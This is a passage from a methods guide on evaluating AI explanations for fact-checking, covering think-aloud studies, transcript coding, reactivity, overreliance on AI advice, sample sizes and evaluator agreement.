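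However, the change had two drawbacks. People with short, readable evidence and plenty of time may not need an explanation at all, which would matter to anyone designing a fact-checking tool. The new question focused on the AI's influence and left this possibility unexamined. The answers also became harder to score, because someone who chooses "Do more research" may think the AI is wrong, or may think it is probably right and want to be sure.

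### The experiment with 208 people

Warren and colleagues then recruited 208 people online and randomly assigned them to one of the three kinds of text. Everyone saw the same eight claims, four of which the AI had judged correctly and four incorrectly. After each decision, participants indicated which information they had used and how useful the explanation had been, but they didn't think aloud.

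Overall, they used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

| | Restated verdict only | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong predictions used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Decisions in which people said they used the explanation | 34.4% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| People who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
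| Helpfulness rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |

The kind of text made no detectable difference to reliance (p = .164), although people rated both kinds of written explanation as more helpful than the restated verdict. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so a smaller one could still exist. The rate at which people used wrong predictions differed by seven points between the two written explanations, which would matter if the difference were real.

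People with a written explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. The walkthrough team feared this for the Eastmere claim, yet these participants didn't use significantly more wrong predictions than the others. This may be because the explanations quoted specific passages, which let people verify them quickly or notice a mistake in the reasoning. Some participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic this way. The result may not apply to longer documents, or to an explanation like the Eastmere one, which describes the source it cites accurately but omits the other.

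Warren and colleagues also conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the AI successfully. The experiment can't establish this, because every group had access to the evidence. The design of the screen does seem to have made people more likely to look at the evidence. Only three of the 208 participants opened none, whereas in earlier studies with links to outside websites, people clicked on the links only 10% to 28% of the time. But the tasks were different, and the question after each claim listed evidence among the things people might have used, so from the second claim onwards participants knew the researchers were interested in it.

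Participants also used the prediction more often when the AI was more certain (63% of the time, against 47%). It is less clear how they interpreted the certainty figures. The AI called one claim about windmills false with 31% certainty, which a reader could easily take to mean that the claim was probably true. The researchers calculated the AI's uncertainty from the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, of the probabilities pᵢ that the model gave to "true", "false" and "not enough information". Entropy is high when the probabilities are similar. The most likely of three options always has a probability of at least a third, so 31% cannot have been the probability that the model gave to its answer. A think-aloud session is a good way to discover misreadings like this, provided the researcher doesn't explain the figure first.

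As in the pre-test, participants complained that they couldn't fully trust the evidence without knowing its source, even though the instructions described it as reasonably reliable. Some tried to guess the source from the format or the language, and some found evidence more credible because it contained statistics.

The paper reports that people who trusted the AI more also used its predictions more, with a correlation of 0.43 across all participants, but it gives a negative correlation for each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The overall and group correlations can't both be right, since the groups had similar average levels of trust and reliance. The group figures average −0.29, which is the correlation the paper reports between trust and the use of evidence, so they may actually describe that relationship.

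### What "why" questions risk

The pre-test script included questions for the researcher to ask participants who weren't voicing their thoughts. Some were fairly open, such as one about their first impression of the screen. Others were about why they had checked the evidence, were confident, or found the explanation useful. The introduction also included a warning that the researcher might ask participants to explain their actions.

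Hertzum calls this relaxed thinking aloud, as opposed to the classic kind with its neutral reminders. Many practitioners prefer it because they want to know participants' reasons, which often aren't volunteered. But asking for reasons can change what participants do next. An editor who has just explained why she opened Evidence 1 has learned that opening evidence is worth explaining, and by the fourth claim she may be checking sources so that she has an answer ready. She may also give a reason that sounds sensible but had nothing to do with her decision.

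The questions could therefore have contributed to the pre-test's main finding, that people were absorbed in the evidence. They probably don't explain all of it, since 64% of participants in the later experiment opened every document without anyone asking them why. Warren and colleagues were also using the sessions to improve a design, so a small distortion mattered less than it would in a study of how often people check. A team can avoid most of the risk by saying "keep talking" while participants work through the claims and asking "why" in the interview.

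### Coding a transcript

An hour of talk produces a long transcript, and it is easy to remember only the most colourful remarks. To avoid this, researchers divide the transcript into segments and give each one a code, a short label for what the person is doing at that point. Some develop the codes as they read. Two of Warren's team did this separately for the interviews and written comments, compared their codes from time to time, settled their differences and then grouped the codes into themes. Others begin with a fixed list based on the question they want to answer. To study how editors treat an explanation, a team might use five codes:

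- **Restates:** repeats the answer or explanation without adding to it
- **Checks:** compares the answer or explanation with the evidence
- **Fills a gap:** supplies a missing fact or reason from her own knowledge
- **Doubts:** questions the answer, the explanation or the certainty
- **Accepts:** agrees or moves on without checking

In this invented 150-word transcript, an editor judges the Eastmere claim. The team has set the certainty panel to open by default, as recommended in the heuristic evaluation, but hasn't changed anything else. A new segment begins whenever the editor does something that needs a different code or turns to a different piece of information.

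| Segment | What the editor says | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Right, so the answer is false, and the reason is that the library renewed its lease in March 2025." | Restates |
| 2 | "I'll open Evidence 1. Lease renewed, March 2025, yes, that matches." | Checks |
| 3 | "And councils normally sign for five years or more, so they must have been planning to keep it open." | Fills a gap |
| 4 | "Sixty-two per cent certain. Hmm, that's lower than the last one. Why would it be that low?" | Doubts |
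| 5 | "I suppose it only had the record of the lease and not the contract itself, so it couldn't be completely sure." | Fills a gap |
| 6 | "Did it actually stay open, though? A lease doesn't prove that." | Doubts |
| 7 | "But where I live, they shut the small branches and kept the main one, so it's probably the same there." | Fills a gap |
| 8 | "There's an Evidence 2 as well, but I've got the reason already, so I don't think I need it." | Accepts |
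| 9 | "Fine. False. I'm marking it false and moving on to the next one." | Accepts |

The order of the codes shows that both times this editor had a doubt, she settled it with something she already knew or assumed. In segment 6, she even asked the right question and could have found the answer with one click. Counting the codes alone would make her look fairly careful, with one check and two doubts in nine segments.

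Her check didn't help either, because she opened the source that the explanation cited. The explanation described it accurately, so comparing the two could only reassure her. A team might want separate codes for checking evidence that an explanation cites and checking evidence that it leaves out.

In the walkthrough, the evaluators expected the editor to ignore the certainty or not to recognise 62% as low. The transcript shows that, with the panel open, she did notice it was low, but that alone didn't make her look at Evidence 2. If other editors do the same, the team should put the reason for the low figure beside it, or show the source's headline as the walkthrough suggested.

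One transcript can't show how common this behaviour is, so the team should look for the same sequence in the other sessions and compare cases where the assistant was right with cases where it was wrong. Editors may fill gaps just as often when the assistant is right, but then the habit usually does no harm and is hard for them to notice. At least two people should code part of the material separately, since some segments can be coded in more than one way. Segment 8, for example, could also count as filling a gap, because the editor assumes that Evidence 2 contains nothing new.

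### The rationalization trap

The code for filling gaps comes from Sevastjanova and El-Assady's argument about explanations of language models in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*. People understand language mostly by intuition, without noticing. When an explanation of a model's answer is incomplete, they fill it in from their knowledge of the world and feel that they understand. But the model may have used the words quite differently, so they can come away with a false picture of how it works.

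Sevastjanova and El-Assady describe several possible outcomes when people read an explanation of a model. If the explanation is faithful and complete, readers reach a true understanding when it fits their mental model or when they are willing to change that model. If they aren't willing, they may explain the mismatch away. Readers who believe an unfaithful explanation adopt a false mental model, which Sevastjanova and El-Assady consider dangerous. Readers who doubt an unfaithful explanation learn nothing about the model, but they aren't misled.

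This is a thought experiment and doesn't include a study of readers. Part of the argument is that language models learn the form of language and not its meaning, which is a much larger claim than an evaluator needs. The behaviour itself has some experimental support. Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews and presented them as the words that had determined a model's judgement of the sentiment. Participants made up reasons why those words mattered.

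The Eastmere transcript contains two versions of the trap. In segment 5, the editor invents a reason for the model's low certainty, which is the kind of mistake Sevastjanova and El-Assady have in mind. In segments 3 and 7, she invents facts about the library to fill gaps, and this would lead her to the wrong verdict even if her mental model of the assistant were accurate. Developers who want people to understand the model should look mainly for invented explanations of its behavior, while a newsroom has more reason to worry about invented facts.

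Using one's own knowledge can help. An editor who knew that Eastmere's library had closed could have rejected the answer immediately. The code shows only that a participant used information from outside the screen, so the researcher has to compare that information with the answer key to find out whether it helped.

### Spoken and written reasoning in other studies

Experts can go further and replace the explanation with their own knowledge. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), Bobek, Rak and colleagues used a think-aloud procedure to interview 39 people about a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The explanations were mostly charts and rules based on a table of data, so the study provides little evidence about wording, but its coding also applies to text. Some mushroom experts talked about the biology of fungi instead of interpreting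 a slide, which the researchers coded as "omission".

They found two reasons for it. Some experts couldn't understand the chart and fell back on what they knew. Others understood it but rejected it, because they identify a mushroom by its species and thought the data useless for that. A participant who says nothing about an explanation may therefore be confused by it or have an informed objection to it, and the researcher has to ask in the interview which it was. The researcher would need to ask the same of an experienced editor who ignores the assistant's explanation and talks about how councils announce closures.

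Researchers can also collect reasoning in writing, which makes larger studies practical. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied words that predict the opposite sentiment from what readers expect. In product reviews, "problems" predicts positive sentiment because satisfied customers write phrases like "no more problems". "Fit" predicts negative sentiment because people mention it mainly when a product doesn't fit.

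Their 300 participants each decided whether four such words suggested a positive or negative review, and then listed situations in which someone might use each word that way. Depending on the group, they had no help, example reviews, common phrases containing the word, a pie chart of how often it appeared in positive and negative reviews, or the chart combined with examples or phrases.

Without help, people chose the right sentiment half the time, no better than guessing. People who saw only the pie chart were significantly more accurate, but they still had trouble listing valid situations. They could read the correct answer off the chart without understanding why it was correct. If the study had recorded only their choices, the chart would have seemed like a successful explanation. Groups that saw only examples or only phrases were significantly better at listing valid situations than the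 group without help.

Qu and colleagues wrote a coding guide to score the 3,447 situations participants listed. A situation was valid if it was relevant to product reviews, included the word and fitted the sentiment the participant chose. Three of the researchers coded 30 lists, discussed their disagreements and revised the guide, then tested it on 30 new lists. Agreement was moderate, and one person coded the rest. The same steps would work for editors' transcripts, although speech is harder to code than short written answers to a set question.

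Writing has its own drawback, because listing situations is a form of explaining. People in this study wrote their lists after choosing a sentiment, so the writing couldn't affect that choice, but it could have made them think harder about the next word. An evaluator who wants to see how hurried editors behave will learn more from listening to them think aloud.

Think-aloud studies can now be larger because software can do the slow work of preparing transcripts. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, a mathematical reasoning puzzle, and used language-processing software to transcribe and code what they said. An attempt to reach 24 is an arithmetic step that software can recognise and check, but deciding whether "Hmm, that's lower than the last one" expresses a doubt or only an observation takes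 judgement. A team that automates the coding of editors' transcripts should therefore first compare the software's codes with those of people who have watched the sessions.

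## Whether thinking aloud changes how people use explanations

The editor in the Eastmere transcript compared the explanation with Evidence 1, wondered why the certainty was low and remarked that a lease doesn't prove a library stayed open. She might have done none of this if she had been working in silence. Psychologists use the term reactivity for changes in behaviour caused by measuring it. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, distinguish positive reactivity, which improves performance, from negative reactivity, which impairs it. Positive reactivity is the bigger worry in a study of explanations, because it would make readers look better at catching wrong answers than they are in their normal work.

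### Three levels of talking

In Ericsson and Simon's theory, the effect of talking depends on what people have to do to produce the words. At Level 1, they say something that is already in their mind as words, such as "renewed in March 2025". At Level 2, they put a nonverbal thought into words, as when they describe a picture. At Level 3, they do extra work between having a thought and saying it. They may filter their thoughts, as drivers did when researchers asked them to report every traffic hazard they noticed. Or they may work out something they weren't thinking about, such as the reason for an action.

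According to the theory, talking changes people's thinking only if the instructions make them attend to information they would otherwise have ignored. Level 3 requests, such as "Why did you accept that answer?", can do this. A less obvious example is "Tell me whatever you notice about the explanation", which requires an editor to keep watching the explanation.

Ericsson and Simon add that when people repeat a task many times, its steps become automatic and leave little to report. An editor who skips explanations out of habit may therefore not mention skipping them.

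### Talking while solving puzzles and using websites

In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies of thinking aloud. According to Double and Birney's summary, simply voicing current thoughts did not affect performance, but people who had to give further information, such as explanations of their thoughts, performed better. One of the three researchers had helped originate the theory, so independent evidence is important. Newer experiments by other researchers mostly agree with the analysis.

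One of these, *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023), randomly assigned 99 people to think aloud or stay silent during a ten-item test of trick questions. One item asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. "First" comes to mind easily, but the answer is second. If thinking aloud made people more reflective, it should have helped them resist such answers, but the study detected no effect. With about 50 people in each group, it could have missed a modest one. Participants also had to report after each question whether the tempting answer had occurred to them, which may have made the silent group more careful too.

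In the Game of 24 study, Wurgaft and colleagues compared 640 participants who thought aloud with 60 who worked silently. On the same problems, the speakers found the solution 49% of the time and the silent group 53% (p = .067). Speakers took 125 seconds on average, and the silent group took 118 (p = .008). The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking slowed people down without changing how they reasoned. But the researchers had excluded about a fifth of the speakers' attempts because the recordings contained nothing relevant, and they could not filter the silent group's attempts the same way.

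The average effect can also be near zero even if thinking aloud affects some people on some tasks. In one study that Double and Birney describe, older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning about abstract patterns. Younger adults didn't benefit, and thinking aloud had no effect on three other tasks. The researchers found no support for the explanation they tested for the gain.

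The kind of thinking aloud seems to affect how people use websites. In *Scrutinising usability evaluation*, Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen compared silence, classic thinking aloud and relaxed thinking aloud, which includes "why" questions. According to a summary in *Usability Testing*, people who did relaxed thinking aloud took longer, moved between pages more, scrolled more and experienced a higher mental workload. The study had only eight participants, according to the usability research firm MeasuringU. Still, extra scrolling and navigation are the kind of behaviour that would lead an editor to evidence she would normally miss.

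In a busy newsroom, even classic thinking aloud may change how people behave. *Thinking aloud in the presence of interruptions and time constraints* found that the effect of talking on success rates, task times and eye movements depended on whether and how researchers interrupted people, but not on time pressure.

### When people have to give reasons

Research on learning helps to explain why giving reasons has a larger effect than voicing thoughts. When learners explain material to themselves, they can notice gaps in their knowledge and connect new information with what they already know. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting people to explain material to themselves moderately improved learning.

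Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested whether having to give reasons for their decisions changes how people use AI advice. Students on a data science course wrote short proposals, and a language model gave each student eight suggestions. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as invented references. In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

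Students who didn't have to give reasons accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, and those who did accepted 41%. Acceptance of sound suggestions didn't differ significantly, at 81% without reasons and 86% with them. If accepting a sound suggestion and rejecting a flawed one both count as correct, requiring reasons raised the share of correct decisions from about 58% to 72%. Yet many of the reasons for accepting flawed suggestions were as thin as "worth adding". Part of the benefit may have come from slowing down. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median decision time was 121 seconds without the requirement and 297 with it.

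These students wrote their reasons, and giving reasons aloud might have a smaller effect. But a researcher who asks an editor "why?" after every verdict imposes much the same requirement, and could reduce a serious overreliance problem to a moderate one during the session.

Li and colleagues' own research is weaker evidence. People solved board-game puzzles with a chat assistant and then solved similar ones alone. Those who put more of their reasoning into the chat tended to do better alone (a correlation of 0.36). But good reasoners may be more inclined to share their reasoning, and the assistant's replies also varied with what people wrote.

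No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to think aloud or stay silent while using AI explanations. The closest evidence is a comparison of two online experiments with a small laboratory study, all of which used pictures of food.

### The food experiments

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. Half the explanations showed four photographs of meals that the AI supposedly considered similar. The other half listed the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised, so that readers could apply general rules about which foods are fatty.

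In the prediction task, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, but most preferred the example photographs.

In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Those without an AI were right 46% of the time, those who saw only the AI's recommendations 68%, and the 65 who also saw explanations 74%. Most of these 65 preferred explanations that listed ingredients to those that showed photographs. Yet when the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with lists (p = .01). Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

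The researchers then asked 11 people to do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. They expected the same preferences as in the online version but found the opposite.

| | Prediction task, online | Decision task, online | Decision task, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw both kinds of explanation | 183 | 65 | 11 |
| Preferred the AI with example photographs | 62% | 37% | 8 of 11 (73%) |
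| Trusted the AI with example photographs more | 58% | 35% | 9 of 11 (82%) |

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking made people think harder. To predict an AI's answers, people have to study the explanations, and in the prediction task they found the lists more demanding than the photographs. When they make their own decisions, they can avoid that effort by following the AI. On this account, having to talk made the 11 participants examine explanations they could otherwise have skipped, so their preferences resembled those in the prediction task. The researchers compare this to cognitive forcing, which uses techniques that make people stop and think, such as having them decide before they see the AI's recommendation.

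### Whether talking was the cause

The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. If 37% of people in general preferred the photographs, the binomial probability that at least eight of 11 would do so is about 2%. The 37% is itself an estimate, based on about 24 of 65 people. Fisher's exact test, which allows for the uncertainty in both samples, gives a p-value of about .04.

But the two groups differed in more than whether they talked. The online participants were crowd workers who spent about ten minutes on the session. The 11 in the laboratory were mostly graduate students in their twenties. They knew that their voices and screens were being recorded, and they discussed their preferences in an interview. Any of these differences could affect how carefully people study an explanation or which kind they like. Without a silent group of similar people in the same laboratory, the study can't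 separate their effects from the effect of talking.

Even if talking was responsible, the effect may have come from participants justifying their decisions rather than simply thinking aloud. One participant said, "Nuts are high in fat, so is dairy, so I agree with that." This sounds like a justification, and Ericsson and Simon would expect a decision to change when people justify it.

The study also didn't measure effort. Its most relevant observation is that many participants said errors were easier to spot with photographs, yet they accepted wrong recommendations more often with photographs than with lists. This reverses the online result. Talking may have made people check lists they would otherwise have skipped, but Buçinca and colleagues give no counts, and the pattern could easily be due to chance in so small a group. They say only that they suspect their explanation is right, and the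 evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

### Why an explanation is not like a menu

The studies that found little or no effect of talking mostly used tasks that people can't do without thinking about the material. A player of the Game of 24 has to think about the numbers whether or not she speaks. Similarly, someone who wants to print a page has to look through the menu for the Print command, even if talking slows her down.

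An editor, however, can mark a claim false without reading the explanation, and the team often wants to know whether she reads it. If she has to keep talking for an hour, she may read an explanation she would otherwise skip, because it gives her something to talk about. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), itself a think-aloud study of AI explanations, acknowledges as a limitation that people who aren't talking may engage less with explanations, especially when little is at stake.

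If talking makes editors more careful, as seems likely, a fault that still misleads them is probably serious. The editor in the Eastmere transcript left Evidence 2 closed while talking, so a silent editor would probably leave it closed too. But if editors do open Evidence 2 while thinking aloud, the team has learned only that they can find and understand it, not that they will open it on an ordinary shift.

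### Feeling that one understands

Talking can also change how well people think they understand. Many people believe they know how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021) reports that people with no training in machine learning can have the same illusion about explanations of a model's predictions.

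An editor who reads the sentence about the lease in silence may feel that she understands the assistant. If she tries to explain aloud how it weighs two sources against each other, she may find that she doesn't know. After a think-aloud session, she could therefore rate her own understanding lower, and more accurately, than people who use the assistant at work rate theirs.

In the interview, the researcher can ask the editor to rate her understanding, explain how the assistant deals with conflicting sources, predict its answer to a new claim, and then rate her understanding again. A large drop suggests that she first overestimated how well she understood the assistant. But some people lower their ratings out of modesty when they have to explain something, so the researcher can also check whether her prediction was right.

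Such ratings are better left until after the last claim, because giving them can also change how people perform. Double and Birney describe an experiment in which older adults rated their confidence after each Raven's problem. This improved the scores of people who were confident in their reasoning and lowered the scores of those who weren't. In later work, the effect was weaker when the question used the word "likely" instead of "confident". Ratings may have affected even the silent participants in the food experiments, since those doing the decision task rated their understanding of each recommendation.

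### Ways to limit the problem

The best safeguard is a silent comparison group. The team assigns editors at random to think aloud or work in silence, and keeps the claims, the room, the researcher and the recording the same. It then compares how often each group opens Evidence 2 and how many wrong answers each accepts. A small study can detect only a large difference, so talking may have had an effect even if the study finds none.

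If there are too few editors for two groups, each editor can judge three claims in silence and then three aloud. The silent claims should come first, because an editor who is used to examining explanations aloud may keep examining them when working in silence. But with this order, practice or tiredness could also cause a difference between the two halves.

Sauro, Atkins and Lewis report in *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?* that evaluators who watched 153 videos of people doing tasks found 36% to 50% more problems when the people were thinking aloud. A team therefore needs participants who think aloud to find out what is wrong with an explanation, and participants who work silently to see how people normally use it.

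Click logs let the team compare the groups without questioning participants. On Warren and colleagues' screen, each piece of evidence stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, so the researchers could tell who had opened it. Reading times are harder to interpret because people may not be reading an open panel, and talking slows them down, by about 6% in the Game of 24. An editor may have kept the explanation open longer only because they were talking.

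Editors can also work in silence and talk over a recording afterwards. Talking afterwards can't change decisions they have already made, but they may be more careful if they know in advance that they will have to account for each one. To avoid this, the researcher can tell them that there will be a recording and an interview, and explain the replay later. The team may miss some faults if editors talk only afterwards. In *Rethinking Thinking Aloud*, a comparison of methods on a single library website, talking during the task revealed more problems than talking afterwards.

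Estimates of reliance should come only from people who worked in silence. Suppose a newsroom checks 600 claims a month with an assistant that is wrong about 30 of them (5%). Suppose also that its editors behave like the students in Tao and colleagues' study, who accepted 41% of wrong answers when they had to give reasons and 65% when they didn't. A team that based its estimate on the sessions with reasons would expect about 12 wrong verdicts a month, but the newsroom would get about 20 because its editors don't have to give reasons in their normal work.

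## How many people are needed, and how far evaluators agree

A study needs far more editors to estimate how many wrong verdicts a newsroom will publish than to find faults in the explanations. Each new person mostly finds faults that earlier ones already revealed, and a formula describes how quickly the number of new faults per person falls.

### The discovery formula

If one person reveals a particular fault with probability p, then n people all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the expected share of faults that at least one of them reveals is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this formula to data from five user tests and six heuristic evaluations. The average p was 0.31, and at that value five people find 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of the faults.

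This is the basis of the popular rule that five users are enough. Nielsen himself advised running several small tests and fixing problems between them. For a medium-sized project, he and Landauer estimated that four evaluations gave the best ratio of benefit to cost, but that up to 16 would still be worth paying for.

The rule also depends heavily on p. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, p ranged from 0.12 for people testing an office suite to 0.58 for evaluators who were experts in both usability and the kind of interface they were inspecting. Five people would find 47% of the faults if p were 0.12 and 99% if it were 0.58, but only 41% if it were 0.10. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* states the rule more carefully, saying that five users reveal about 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users on the tasks tested.

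A team can estimate p from its own results. If one evaluator finds F₁ faults on average and a pair finds F₂ between them, then p = 2 − F₂/F₁, and the total number of faults is F₁/p. In the inspection of the fact-checking assistant, Ines found three faults and Marek and Joy found two each, so F₁ is 2.33. The three possible pairs found 4, 3 and 4, so F₂ is 3.67. That makes p about 0.43 and the total about 5.4, which suggests the evaluators missed one or two faults. But fitting the formula to the results for one, two and three evaluators together gives a total of about 4.5. Nielsen and Landauer found that such estimates varied widely until about six people had taken part.

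The formula assumes that people's findings are independent and that all faults are equally easy to find, but neither is quite true. For example, a researcher may recognise a problem more easily after seeing it in an earlier session. Differences between faults probably matter more. Suppose half the faults have a p of 0.52 and the other half 0.10. The average is still 0.31, but five people would find 97% of the easy faults and 41% of the hard ones, which is 69% overall instead of 84%. In the test of the office suite, 15 users revealed 145 problems, 76 of which were each seen with only one user, so there were probably more to find. The same difficulty affects any fixed number of people, including the ten, give or take two, that Hwang and Salvendy recommended in 2010.

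### Faults that appear in only some explanations

Suppose a fault appears in one explanation in ten, and each editor reads six explanations chosen at random. Then 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, of editors will see it. If 31% of those notice it, the probability p that any one editor finds the fault is 0.47 × 0.31, or about 0.145. The probability that at least one of five editors finds it is 1 − 0.855⁵, or about 54%. The team would need 11 editors to reach 80%.

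This calculation holds only if each editor reads a different random set of explanations. If all five read the same six, there is a 53% chance that none of the six contains the fault, in which case recruiting more editors won't help. The chance that the five find it drops to about 40%.

A team looking for unknown faults should therefore vary the explanations between editors. If it suspects a particular fault, such as missing evidence, it can put an example in every editor's set, as the think-aloud study did with the Eastmere claim. If p is 0.31, the chance that at least one of five editors notices the fault is then 84%.

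Nielsen and Landauer point out that a user test reveals a problem only if the user experiences it and the researcher notices. Without an answer key, the researcher won't notice when an editor believes a false explanation, so p may be close to zero for the most dangerous faults.

### What a small sample cannot rule out

If five editors judge the Eastmere claim and the explanation misleads none of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of all editors it would mislead is 45%. At that rate, about one group of five in 20 would have nobody misled, because 0.55⁵ is 0.05. In general, when nobody in a group of n is misled, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Ten editors lower it to 26%, but it takes 29 to get below 10% and 59 to get below 5%.

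The team can't reach 30 by counting each of five editors' judgements on six claims separately. An editor who opens all the evidence for one claim is likely to do so for the next, so her six judgements contain less information than one judgement from each of six people.

If the explanation misleads one of the five editors, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 66% (a 90% confidence interval). The team should write "one of the five editors", because "20% of editors" sounds like an estimate. But a single case does show that the explanation can mislead someone, and a transcript may show how.

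### The evaluator effect

Different evaluators tend to find different faults in the same material, which researchers call the evaluator effect. They usually measure it by any-two agreement. For each pair of evaluators, they divide the number of faults that both found by the number that either found, and then average the results across pairs. Ines and Marek shared one of the four faults they found between them (25%), Ines and Joy shared two of three (67%), and Marek and Joy shared none of four (0%), so the any-two agreement for the three evaluators is 31%.

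*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed 11 studies of heuristic evaluation, cognitive walkthrough and think-aloud, and found that average agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. None of the three methods was consistently better than the others. Both novices and experienced evaluators disagreed about which problems they found, whether cosmetic or severe, and about how severe the problems were. *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* (Sauro) later collected 33 agreement figures, with a median of 27%. The median was 59% when evaluators had watched the same participants.

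Evaluators disagree a good deal even when they analyse identical recordings. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four people analysed the same four sessions and detected 93 problems in total. All four detected the same 20% of these problems, and 46% were each detected by only one person. *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014) repeated the exercise with 19 experienced professionals and recordings of five users. The nine who analysed moderated sessions reported, on average, 33% of the problems found by the nine as a group.

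In Rolf Molich's comparisons, professional teams that planned their own studies of the same product agreed on few of the problems they reported. In the first comparison, which Sauro describes, four teams evaluated a calendar program and reported 162 problems, only one of which appeared on all four lists. Agreement averaged about 4%. The teams chose their own tasks, users and methods, so they were partly testing different things. In a later comparison on a hotel's website, agreement was 17% among teams that ran user tests and 10.5% among those that did heuristic evaluations.

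Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that someone is mistaken. If two evaluators each find a random 31% of the faults, both will find about 10% of them and at least one will find 52%, so their agreement will be only 18%. Hertzum and Jacobsen also attribute low agreement to vague goals, procedures and criteria for what counts as a problem. A team can reduce this vagueness with a shared answer key and a written definition of a fault. Choosing more experienced evaluators may not help much. Sauro reports that practitioners and students both had 37% agreement in Capra's *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* (2006).

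The agreement figure also depends on when two entries count as the same fault. If the team had not merged Joy's and Ines's entries about the hidden certainty, agreement between Joy and Ines would have been 25% instead of 67%, and the average for the three evaluators would have been 17% instead of 31%. Sauro found only one study that stated its rule for matching problems.

High agreement isn't a sign of a good inspection either. Ines and Joy agreed more than any other pair, and both missed the worst fault. Hertzum and Jacobsen recommend using several evaluators, which makes the combined list of faults more complete, although the evaluators still disagree.

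### Can experiments show which method is best?

If people using the same method find such different faults, an experiment with a few evaluators per method may mostly compare the people. Gray and Salzman (1998), in *Damaged Merchandise?*, made this criticism of five influential experiments, including the one by Jeffries and colleagues that favoured heuristic evaluation. An unusually good or bad evaluator, whom they call a wildcard, can decide the result in a group of three but has much less effect in a group of 20. They accept that a handful of users may be enough to find problems in a product, but object to using groups of that size to compare methods.

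They also object to ranking methods by the number of problems found. Some suspected problems are real (hits) and others aren't (false alarms), so a method can score well by raising many false alarms. Their main evidence comes from R. W. Bailey and colleagues, who built several versions of the imaginary telephone directory service that Nielsen and Molich had used. One version corrected all 29 problems found by heuristic evaluation. Another corrected only two, which the researchers had found by watching people use the original. Correcting those two shortened task times, and the version with all 29 corrections did no better. An experiment with a graphical version had the same outcome.

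Gray and Salzman take this to suggest that heuristic evaluation may produce many more false alarms than hits. The evidence is thin, because each version in the first experiment had only five users, a kind of small sample they criticise elsewhere, and total task time was the only measure, as they acknowledge. Time would be a particularly poor test of whether a problem with an explanation is real, because an editor who believes a wrong answer finishes quickly.

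Another study they cite, by John and Mashyna, compared a cognitive walkthrough with a user test, problem by problem. The walkthrough predicted 18 problems that the user test could have revealed, and the user test revealed 37 that the walkthrough could have predicted. Only two problems were on both lists. Grouping problems into broad categories, such as "menu problems", would have made the methods appear to agree much more.

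The replies mostly accepted the criticism but disagreed about what should follow from it. Mackay, in *Triangulation within and across HCI disciplines*, argued that no single study can be conclusive and that researchers should approach the same question with different techniques. In her experiment on a computer tutor, people learned as much from tips that arrived at random as from tips related to what they were doing, yet all but one enjoyed the related tips and disliked the random ones. A test of learning alone would have favoured the random tutor because it was cheaper, even though people found it intrusive.

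*Is the notion of validity valid in HCI practice?* defends practitioners on different grounds. It argues that they use methods to supplement one another, so scoring each method's validity or thoroughness helps to compare methods but not to evaluate a particular product.

Woolrych, Hornbæk and colleagues (2011), in *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes*, doubt that experiments compare methods at all. Evaluators have to choose tasks, participants and ways of searching for problems, and the published method specifies few of these choices. Even evaluators with a written procedure find some problems by other means. In Jeffries and colleagues' experiment, those using guidelines attributed 34% of their reported problems to earlier experience with the system and 23% to side effects of applying the technique.

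*Dogmas in the assessment of usability evaluation methods* (Hornbæk, 2010) also questions the assumption that usability problems exist whether or not an evaluator finds them. This matters less for some faults in explanations. For example, whether the assistant omitted Evidence 2 is a matter of fact, although evaluators can still disagree about whether the omission would mislead an editor.

A team can't rely on a published ranking to choose methods for the fact-checking assistant. If the team compares methods itself, Gray and Salzman recommend having several people judge the reported problems without knowing which method produced them, and measuring how far those judges agree.

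### Agreement on transcript codes

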